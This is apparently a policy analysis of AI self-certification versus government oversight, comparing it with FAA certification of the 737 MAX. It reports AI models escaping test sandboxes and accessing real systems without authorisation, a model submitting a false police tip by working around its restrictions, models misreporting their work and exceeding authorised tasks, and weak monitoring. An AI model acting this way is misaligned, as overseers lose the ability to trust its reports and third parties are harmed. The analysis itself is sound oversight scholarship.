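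A company that causes a disaster can lose no more than it owns, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, made a related point to AP, saying that the American people bear the costs of developers' unsafe decisions.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model could contribute to a disaster that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $10 trillion, roughly a third of what the US economy produces in a year. The company that makes the model is worth $1 trillion. Assume a court would make the company pay until it had nothing left, and that everyone weighs a loss by multiplying its size by its probability.

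Society's expected loss is then $10 trillion × 0.001, or $10 billion a year, so removing the risk would be worth up to that amount each year. The company's expected loss is $1 trillion × 0.001, or $1 billion a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $3 billion a year would therefore be worthwhile for society but leave the company's shareholders worse off.

If a disaster has a yearly probability p and would cause damage D, society would pay up to p × D a year to prevent it completely. A company worth W would pay up to p × D or p × W, whichever is smaller. When the damage exceeds the company's worth, the company would pay only the fraction W/D of what prevention is worth to society. That fraction does not depend on p, so the company and its critics could agree about how likely a disaster is and still disagree about how much to spend on preventing it.

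| Damage | Company's worth | Yearly chance | Most that society would pay per year | Most that the company would pay per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | $1 trillion | 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| $10 trillion | $1 trillion | 1 in 100 | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| $200 billion | $1 trillion | 1 in 1,000 | $200 million | $200 million |
| $200 billion | $5 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $200 million | $5 million |

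Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposes making AI developers strictly liable for the harm their products cause, as other manufacturers are. In theory, this would work well for a $1 trillion company facing a possible $200 billion disaster, because the company would have as much reason as society to prevent the harm. California's law counts $1 billion of property damage as catastrophic, so a very large company could pay for many disasters that meet the law's definition.

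Liability works much less well for small companies. A company worth $5 billion would ignore most of a $200 billion loss, which is a problem for laws that exempt developers with low revenue from their main duties. Liability also works less well for misuse than for ordinary defects, because a victim would have to trace the attack to the model and persuade a court that the developer was responsible as well as the attacker. If the $1 trillion company thought it had a 50% chance of losing that case, it would pay at most $500 million a year to prevent the $10 trillion disaster.

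The example also considers only shareholders' money and leaves out the people who run the company. They would have to live through a pandemic like everyone else, and some of them clearly worry about the dangers. Anthropic warned investors of potential existential risks to humanity in the prospectus for its share offering, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Rep. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants criminal as well as civil liability, and the threat of prison could still deter an executive whose company had no money left to lose. But concern alone may not close a gap of $9 billion a year, especially while a company's rivals are not spending the same.

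### What the government knows and companies do not

Johnson defended self-regulation in an interview with CNN, saying Congress is "obviously less qualified" than the people building the technology to know its details. Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, replied that by this reasoning Congress could never pass laws on medicine, energy or airplanes.

Johnson is right that legislators would be bad at writing technical tests and that developers understand their own models best. But Congress usually leaves technical details to an expert agency. Roll Call reports, for example, that under the framework Cantwell published in October, NIST would set the standards and update them as the risks changed.

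The government is also better placed than private organisations to test models for weapons risks. Gottheimer argued on 17 November that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk. At the July hearing, Cantwell worried that models could help with enriching uranium and designing the trigger of a nuclear bomb. Because much of bomb design is secret, even an honest developer cannot certify its model against these risks without cleared staff. Ramzanali proposed using the biologists and nuclear weapons experts the government already employs, including those at the national laboratories.

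Gottheimer's case for clearances is strongest for nuclear weapons. It is weaker for biology because scientists publish much of the relevant research openly, and SecureBio, a private group, found a weakness in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Yet descriptions of his bill list cyber, chemical, biological and radiological threats but not nuclear weapons.

Officials could also give clearances to private testers, which would weaken Gottheimer's argument against relying on them. Secrecy also has drawbacks. Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wants the Commerce Department to oversee AI safety in public view, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus". In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute objects to the secrecy of the existing voluntary scheme. Secrecy would be even harder to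 accept from an agency that could block a release, because a company cannot easily contest evidence that it is not allowed to see.

### An outside audit or a government veto

Outside audits have the broadest support of any remedy. Rep. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, says that both the large developers and safety advocates back third-party auditing (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, has said he wants a role for "independent judges". The White House now supports the idea too. Officials had previously distrusted many evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*).

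An audit would resolve most of the concern about conflicts of interest, as long as the auditor tests the model directly and the company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. Congress could address Blumenthal's complaint by making the existing promises legally binding, with penalties for breaking them. Neither concern requires the government to approve each release.

Competing companies need a common minimum standard, because if auditors checked each company only against its own standard, a company could still gain an advantage by setting a lower one. A common standard could work without a veto, as it does for American car makers, but fines as small as California's would not deter a company that expected to earn billions by launching first.

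The argument from unpaid harm supports a veto as well as an audit. Suppose the $1 trillion company could remove its 1-in-1,000 risk by delaying a release, at a cost of $3 billion. Even if an auditor confirmed the risk exactly, the company would do better by releasing the model, because most of the possible loss would fall on other people. Someone who counts the full $10 trillion of possible harm must therefore be able to require the delay. Congress could instead require developers to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect the models, but insurers have limited capital too. Whoever holds the veto must also count what users lose by waiting. If the delay cost users another $8 billion, its total cost would be $11 billion, more than the $10 billion of expected harm, and the model should be released.

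Gottheimer's point about clearances supports government testing more directly than it supports a veto, since CAISI can already test models in classified settings without veto power. It supports a veto when officials can tell a company that its model failed but not why. The company then cannot weigh the finding properly, so it makes little sense to leave the decision to the company.

Lawmakers do not always say which of these remedies they want. Ramzanali (2026) argues fairly clearly in *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* that the government should require testing before deployment and require developers to reduce the risks that testing finds, but should not ban open-weight models. Cantwell's framework calls for continuous testing by the government and third parties, but an aide told Roll Call that later negotiations would have to settle how to enforce it, and mentioned civil or criminal penalties.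 A lawmaker persuaded mainly by the arguments about classified evidence and harm too large to compensate would want a narrow veto, covering nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and the most destructive cyberattacks, and could leave most other risks to audits and the courts.

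## What the record of company self-testing shows

The arguments against self-certification are mostly about companies' incentives. There is also evidence about what companies have done, and five questions help in judging it. Did the company test its model? Did it publish the results? Did it act on a bad result, even when that was expensive? Did outsiders who examined the evidence agree with the company? When something went wrong, did the company notice and report it quickly?

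OpenAI and Anthropic supply most of the evidence, partly because both publish long accounts of their tests. They do fairly well on the first two questions and have mixed results on the other three.

### Releases that companies held back

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter biological safeguards than it had put on any earlier model. It added them as a precaution because, unlike with earlier models, it could not rule out that Opus 4 could substantially help a person with basic technical training make a biological weapon. The tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) did not establish that the model could do this. The most important safeguards were classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content.

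These classifiers have lost Anthropic some business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says they also block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. He said this in a reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had criticised the company. Zvi reprints the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

The safeguards also failed for a long time without anyone at the company noticing. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a chemical and biological classifier and retroactively raised its risk estimate for that period, though to no more than "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had acted on an inconclusive test at some disadvantage to itself, as a regulator would want, but then did not check well enough that the safeguard kept working. An outside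 tester who regularly tried forbidden requests on the public product might have found the gap sooner.

Anthropic's decision about Mythos in spring 2026 is better evidence for self-testing. The company first had Mythos-class models in February. In April it announced that it would not release Mythos to the public, because the model could find serious flaws in nearly all widely used software. Instead, it gave access to selected companies so that they could repair their systems first. Models of this class became generally available in June, once Anthropic had stronger cyber safeguards. Amodei says the delay probably lost the company much of its lead of several months.

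No law required any of this, though it concerned a real national security risk. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos*, accepted Anthropic's account of the danger largely on trust, but he gave a sensible reason. Anthropic had demonstrated many of the flaws publicly and the largest technology firms were working with it, so a bluff would have come out quickly. Still, a private company chose who could defend themselves first. The federal government, whose systems needed repair as much as anyone's, was then trying to stop using Anthropic's products.

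OpenAI's postponement of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to interpret. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it on 28 September. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had shown more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. The model sometimes gave false accounts of what it had done, and it went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

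The decision was probably expensive, because it came on the eve of OpenAI's developer conference and on the day Anthropic launched a rival model. But OpenAI was also under outside pressure. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* mentions a Senate hearing on "rogue AI" that week and a motion by Florida's attorney general asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without external verification. It is hard to know what the company would have done without this pressure.

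Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the company's assessment, as quoted by Zvi, it did about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, the model already on the market, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. GPT-6 Astra was a modest standard to match, because in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute it had been more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to make unauthorised attacks on a target through software the target relied on, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

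Inaccurate reporting was one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have had good reasons to think the fault in GPT-6.2 was tolerable. But someone who does not know what standard OpenAI applied in September cannot tell whether the new model met it in November or whether OpenAI had lowered it.

### Tests that did damage themselves

The July breach of Hugging Face happened during an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of the sealed test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. OpenAI was testing how dangerous a model was before releasing it, as critics want developers to do, and the test itself harmed an outside company.

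Later investigation turned up similar unauthorised access to systems of the United Nations and the Australian government that OpenAI's first disclosure had not covered, Asianet Newsable reports. Then on 20 September another OpenAI research model, which was supposed to be offline during training, reached a public chatbot. This time a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but it still took about two and a half hours to stop the training run, according to Mint. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most powerful models.

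Anthropic had the same kind of problem but did not know it until OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted it to search its own records, as the company acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Staff began the search on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations that day, and eventually reviewed about 141,000 transcripts. On 30 July the company announced that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet, so the models did not need to break out of it. The models were also running without their usual cyber safeguards.

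The search had missed a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

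A rival's disclosure led Anthropic to three of the incidents, and preparing for an outside reviewer led it to the fourth. Its routine monitoring found none of them because, for most evaluations, the company had reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. This supports a duty to disclose incidents at least as much as it supports outside testing. Krishnan reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, asked senators at a hearing on 30 September for more public reporting of this kind.

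Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. According to Calvin's list of criticisms, the company told Congress in a letter that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and did not show misaligned goals, and it later walked the letter back. By the end of August it also faulted the models for explaining away signs that the systems they were attacking were real, and for being willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The first explanation was more favorable to Anthropic, and no authority had the evidence to question it. To its credit, the company published the less favorable one itself within about a month.

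On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a further set of unintended actions on real websites, including some run by government agencies. Most were cases of what it calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*). In the best-known case, the company had asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model submitted an invented witness tip on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Its instructions forbade logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but did not mention submitting forms.

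The tip went to spam and never reached a detective, and Anthropic called the real-world impact of all these incidents minimal. The model submitted the tip on 18 July, Anthropic found it on 28 September, and the police heard about it on 7 October. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the police calling the two-month delay "unacceptable". After finding the tip, Anthropic shut down the automated process that had produced it and added a further check for future tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

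The time that companies took to notice such incidents varied enormously:

| Incident | When it happened | When the company noticed | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 in a cyber evaluation | January 2026 | August | 9 September |
| Three other Claude models in cyber evaluations | From April 2026 | From 23 July | 30 July |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and the false police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 9 October |
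| OpenAI research model in training | 20 September 2026 | 15 minutes later | 25 September |

Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip and another nine to tell the police. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that monitors poorly can comply and still report an incident months after it happened. To prevent such delays, a statute would also need to require developers to monitor for incidents.

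Government testers have had accidents too. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's cybersecurity tests. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose. Moving tests from companies to a public agency would therefore not remove this danger, and would increase it if the agency's security were weaker than the developer's.

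Self-certification depends on a company knowing what happens in its own tests, and these incidents are evidence that a company may not. For about seven months, Anthropic did not know that one of its models had been on the open internet during a test that was meant to be a simulation. An authority that relied on the company's account of the test would have made the same mistake. None of the incidents involved a person using a model to build a weapon, and the known damage was small.

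### What METR made of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers the company's models from February to July, rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in the previous report. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The report supports this rating with a chain of claims. Three of the main ones are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment, and that monitoring and other controls would probably limit the harm from lesser forms.

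METR is about as independent a reviewer as the field has. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. Even so, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had tight limits. The reviewers relied only on the company's internal version of the report and called the exercise relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

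Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

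The outside experts in this review agreed with the company's answer, which is some evidence that self-testing worked in this case. But the conclusion holds only while models are too weak to do the damage, so the company has to justify it again for every stronger model, and according to the reviewers, Anthropic's methods may not be good enough to do that.

The review did not cover chemical or biological weapons, which the risk report treats separately, so its criticism does not automatically apply to weapons tests. Those tests measure uplift, whereas a misalignment test looks for a tendency that the model may be hiding. Anthropic also has longer practice with misuse, so its evidence there could well be better. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's policy had so far come into force mainly because of the risk of human misuse.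 But the difference between the internal and public versions is still relevant to weapons. If a public safety report can look more reassuring than the evidence behind it on one risk, a legislator should not assume that the public chapter on biological weapons is any fuller.

METR examined another section of the same risk report in more depth, the one on the danger that AI takes over much of the work of developing better AI. Its researchers spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also concluded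 that the public report understated how much the company's development was speeding up. In May, METR (2026) had criticised the equivalent section of the February report for not adequately supporting its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the published text.

If a well-informed outsider thinks a model may have crossed a company's threshold and the company disagrees, the company decides. For automated research, a wrong decision may still do only modest harm in 2026. The same disagreement would be far more serious if the threshold concerned help in making a pathogen.

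### Companies change their own rules

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to slow down or stop if it could not show that its safeguards were keeping up with its models. Version 3.0, which replaced version 2.2 in early 2026, dropped that promise. Zvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the promise when making important decisions, and he calls the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

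In exchange, the company promised more disclosure. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, keeps a public roadmap of planned safety work, and says it will work towards regular outside review. METR's reviews came out of this new practice. The change improved Anthropic's record on publishing and outside checks but weakened its obligation to act on what outsiders find. Amodei defends the revision as necessary for flexibility, and he has a point, since the first version dates from 2023 and some of its assumptions about how to measure danger now look wrong.

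The new policy also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every developer should have to do. In making this distinction, Anthropic comes close to conceding that its own framework falls short of what safety requires, and that only a rule binding its competitors would close the gap.

Other developers have revised their frameworks too. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework allowing it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to disclose this publicly and to keep its own protections above the rival's. The same revision removed persuasion from the framework's tracked categories. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to the risks in its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Anthropic's August 2026 report lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for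 novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report.

Some of these changes were surely improvements. But a company that follows its framework in 2026 may be following an easier one than it had in 2024, so compliance alone is a poor way to judge its record over time.

Outside researchers have also tried to measure compliance. In 2025, Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored 16 companies on the eight voluntary commitments that the Biden White House had collected from AI developers since 2023. They broke each commitment into specific criteria and counted only public evidence. OpenAI came first with 83%, while the average was little more than half. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter limits on AI, has a panel of experts grade the leading developers for its AI Safety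 Index. No company scored higher than a C+ in the December 2025 edition.

A low score on such a scale can mean that a company did nothing, or that it acted without disclosing it. This ambiguity is clearest for security, because a careful company would not describe its defences in detail. High scores are ambiguous too, because a company can earn points by publishing a policy that it applies badly. Neither scorecard tests any models. The scorecards are good evidence that voluntary commitments produce very uneven behaviour across the industry, but weaker evidence about which companies are safe.

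### What outsiders cannot see

METR had more access than any outside group before it, but it could share only part of what it learned. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. METR had secured the right to say that redactions existed and whether they mattered. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, admitted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a fair reason, and it would be an even better one for redacting the results of biological tests. But the public now has to trust METR, instead of Anthropic, about the evidence it can't see.

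David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and wrote in an essay that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". Zvi quotes the essay at length in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Robinson was better placed than almost anyone to see how far OpenAI's published accounts of its tests differed from the tests themselves. But he blames culture more than missing rules, so his resignation is evidence against self-testing and only weak support for any particular law.

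The known cases of restraint are also a biased sample. The public hears that self-testing worked when a company announces that it has held back a model, but usually hears nothing when staff explain away a worrying result and the release goes ahead. Outsiders therefore can't work out how often bad results have led to delays, which is the figure that would settle much of the argument. Reported incidents are biased in the opposite direction, because a developer that searches 481 million transcripts and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that never searched.

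The absence of any biological disaster publicly traced to an AI model is, so far, very weak evidence about the size of the risk. Suppose the yearly chance of such a disaster has been either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 50 since May 2025, when Anthropic first found that it could not rule out serious biological help from one of its models. The second risk is twenty times as large as the first, but the chance of seeing no disaster in the roughly 18 months since then would be similar in both cases, at about 99.8% for the lower risk and 97% for the higher.

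## How aviation certifies aircraft and what the 737 MAX showed

An airliner may not carry passengers in the United States until the FAA has approved its design, its factory and the aircraft itself. The agency delegates most of the checking to the manufacturer's staff, but it can block an aircraft's release, a power the government lacks over AI. The 737 MAX had passed every step of this process before two of the planes crashed and killed 346 people, so the case is mainly evidence of how an approval regime can fail.

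### From design to grounding

The process starts with published standards, which a manufacturer can read before it designs anything. Some of them are numerical. For an airliner's systems, FAA guidance ranks failures by their consequences and sets a maximum probability for each rank:

| Severity of failure | Typical consequence | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
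| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

Manufacturers must also ensure that no single fault, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophic failure. A manufacturer that rates a possible failure as catastrophic therefore needs much stronger evidence, and often a different design.

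Next, the manufacturer tests and analyses its design to show that it meets the standards. If the FAA agrees, it issues a type certificate. A new version of an existing aircraft needs only an amended certificate, and the review focuses on the changes and the parts they affect. Boeing took this route with the MAX, the twelfth derivative of an aircraft first certified in 1967, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation.

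When an aircraft is too new for the existing standards, the FAA works out criteria for the design in documents called issue papers, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq (2026). This can take years. At a House hearing in December 2025, makers of electric air taxis complained about the lack of clear standards for their designs, and the subcommittee's chairman noted that none of these aircraft had a type certificate yet.

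A production certificate then allows a factory to build the approved design. Each finished aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the design and is safe to operate. Inspectors at this last step look for manufacturing faults, so a correctly built aircraft will pass even if its design is dangerous.

Oversight continues after an aircraft enters service. Manufacturers must report certain failures and defects to the FAA within 24 hours of identifying them, and airlines file their own reports. The National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA, investigates accidents. The FAA can order repairs or ground a whole fleet. It grounded Boeing's 787 in January 2013 after two battery fires, and the grounding lasted three and a half months, until Boeing decided to enclose the battery in a titanium box.

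### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

The FAA has delegated certification work for more than half a century. Its current programme, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), dates from 2005. The FAA meant to leave well-understood, low-risk items to the manufacturers' ODA units so that its own engineers could concentrate on new or safety-critical ones. But in 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

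View from the Wing defends delegation on practical grounds. The FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers to Boeing's 40,000 or so engineers, so repeating all of Boeing's work would require an engineering staff about the size of Boeing's. The safety record before the MAX crashes also supports delegation. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines operated more than 10 million flights a year and had one passenger death.

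The obvious weakness is the conflict of interest. In a 2016 Boeing survey of its employees who represent the FAA, 39% of those who answered said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

The FAA was also badly placed to supervise them. After the crashes, it commissioned a panel of American and foreign aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review. The panel found that 45 FAA employees, 24 of them engineers, oversaw about 1,500 Boeing representatives. It also found that Boeing's internal procedures made it hard for the representatives to raise concerns directly with the FAA.

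### How a dangerous design won approval

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Two sensors on the fuselage measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. If that sensor showed too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down, without any command from the pilots. A falsely steep reading would therefore make MCAS push the nose down in normal flight, and it could do so again after the pilots had corrected it.

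Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", the mildest category in the table above. It assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. Federal guidance allowed them four seconds. But in a Boeing simulator in November 2012, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as "catastrophic". If Boeing had rated the failure as catastrophic, the rule against single faults would have prohibited relying on one sensor.

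Boeing recorded the ten-second result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA about the result, although at least four Boeing employees authorised to represent the agency knew about it. Boeing said it had no duty to share the documents, and the committee conceded that the rules did not require Boeing to do so.

Boeing also had commercial reasons to make MCAS look minor. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX. The discount could have cost Boeing $200 million to almost $400 million. In June 2013, employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". One of the FAA's representatives at Boeing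 agreed to this.

In March 2016, Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it also worked at lower speeds and could move the stabiliser roughly four times as far. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed, so the hazard rating no longer described the system Boeing was going to sell. The chief project engineer, who approved the redesign, later told the committee that he had not known that MCAS depended on one sensor or could activate repeatedly, and had not known about the ten-second test.

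Within hours of that approval, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. Boeing never submitted certification documents describing the change, according to AINonline's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). Courthouse News reports that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but its certification engineers and the staff who decided on pilot training did not. Poor communication within the FAA was therefore part of the failure.

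Meanwhile, the FAA delegated more of the certification work to Boeing, going from 28 of 87 tasks (32%) in 2013 to 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016. The 79 included the plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The international panel found that the FAA had at first kept the MCAS safety documents and then delegated them too.

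The FAA wanted to review the riskiest items itself, but it relied on Boeing to identify the significant changes. Boeing did not list MCAS among them, so the FAA's reviewers paid it little attention (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). Even a large and honest FAA staff could have missed the danger if it was looking at the items Boeing had chosen.

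### The crashes and the delay in grounding the fleet

The first warning came on 28 October 2018, when a newly fitted sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to switch off the power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain's entry in the maintenance log did not mention switching off the power. The next day the same aircraft took off with a different crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

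On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times in six minutes, and all 157 people on board died. Investigators also criticised maintenance, particularly at Lion Air, but an airliner should be able to survive a mechanic's mistake or a broken sensor.

The FAA could have grounded the fleet after the first crash. In December 2018 its own analysts estimated that the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not correct the software, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction. FAA engineers began asking Boeing detailed questions about MCAS in January 2019. They concluded in a report that an independent reviewer could not have understood the system from Boeing's safety assessment. The report was still with FAA managers when the second aircraft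 crashed. The United States grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

Investigators disagreed about whether anyone had broken the certification rules. House Transportation Committee Democrats (2020) argued that relying on a single sensor contradicted an existing FAA requirement. The committee's leading Republicans said that the FAA had followed its process and that some of the assumptions behind it were wrong, according to AJOT. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that Republicans dismissed the Democratic staff's report as "partisan". The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General concluded in February 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the process did not deal properly with new technology in old designs.

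The Democrats' account implies that a good rule existed and nobody enforced it, while the inspector general's implies that a company can follow every procedure and still sell a dangerous product. The second possibility is more worrying for anyone designing a new regime, because better enforcement alone would not prevent it.

### What Congress and the FAA changed

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addresses several of these failures. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command, and must report later changes that would alter what they submitted. The FAA may not delegate findings about critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. The agency approves the individual members of ODA units, and it can impose larger fines on a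 company that puts undue pressure on them.

Earlier fines were tiny compared with Boeing's profits. The company paid $12 million in a 2015 settlement over safety and quality problems, and its gross profit in 2018 was nearly $20 billion. In February 2021 the FAA charged it another $5.4 million for failing to meet its obligations under that settlement, and Boeing paid about $1.2 million more to settle two cases involving pressure on ODA staff.

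The FAA has since taken a larger role in certification, and the process has become slower. It approved the smallest version of the MAX, the MAX-7, on 3 August 2026 after what the FAA (2026) called "almost a decade" of review. The agency carried out or directly reviewed much of the safety-critical work, and required changes to the flight-control software, the cockpit alerts and the engine anti-ice system. The inspector general still lists two of its 14 recommendations as open, including one to update the rule on how the FAA reviews changes to existing designs.

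More government involvement does not guarantee independence. Senate Commerce Committee investigators found that while the FAA was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again, Boeing improperly influenced the agency's simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. The original certification had relied on a wrong assumption about those reaction times.

Government inspectors did not prevent the next accident either. On 5 January 2024, a panel filling an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months earlier (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2024). At that time FAA employees, not Boeing's, issued the final airworthiness certificate for every MAX. The bolts that should have held the panel in place were missing, and the finished cabin wall would have hidden this from anyone inspecting the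 completed aircraft. After the accident, the FAA limited production to 38 MAX aircraft a month, and it had raised the limit to 47 by summer 2026, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026).

The FAA had tried to give final certification back to Boeing in August 2023. View from the Wing reports that the inspector general found the agency had no objective criteria for doing so and was relying on only three inspections for the 787. In a more careful second attempt, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternating weeks from 29 September 2025. This also allowed the agency to move inspectors to earlier stages of production (FAA, 2025), where they could have seen missing bolts.

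In July 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that it was fully returning this task to Boeing. It cited eight months of "comparable production quality findings" between the weeks when Boeing performed the task and the weeks when the FAA did. It promised to keep inspecting and auditing the factories.

This was a sensible test, and better evidence than a company's assurance that its inspectors are reliable. But the FAA's statement gives no figures, and Boeing's inspectors knew that the agency was comparing their results with its own. The test was also too small to reveal much about rare faults. Even at 47 MAX aircraft a month, Boeing would have certified only about 190 in its half of the eight months. If its inspectors missed a dangerous fault in one aircraft in 1,000, there would be only about a 17% chance that the group included such an aircraft.

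### How far the comparison with AI holds

The steps of aviation certification correspond only partly to anything an AI regulator would do:

| Aviation | Nearest equivalent for AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | Approval of a model and its safeguards | AI has few settled standards |
| Amended type certificate | Approval of an updated model | Developers update models far more often |
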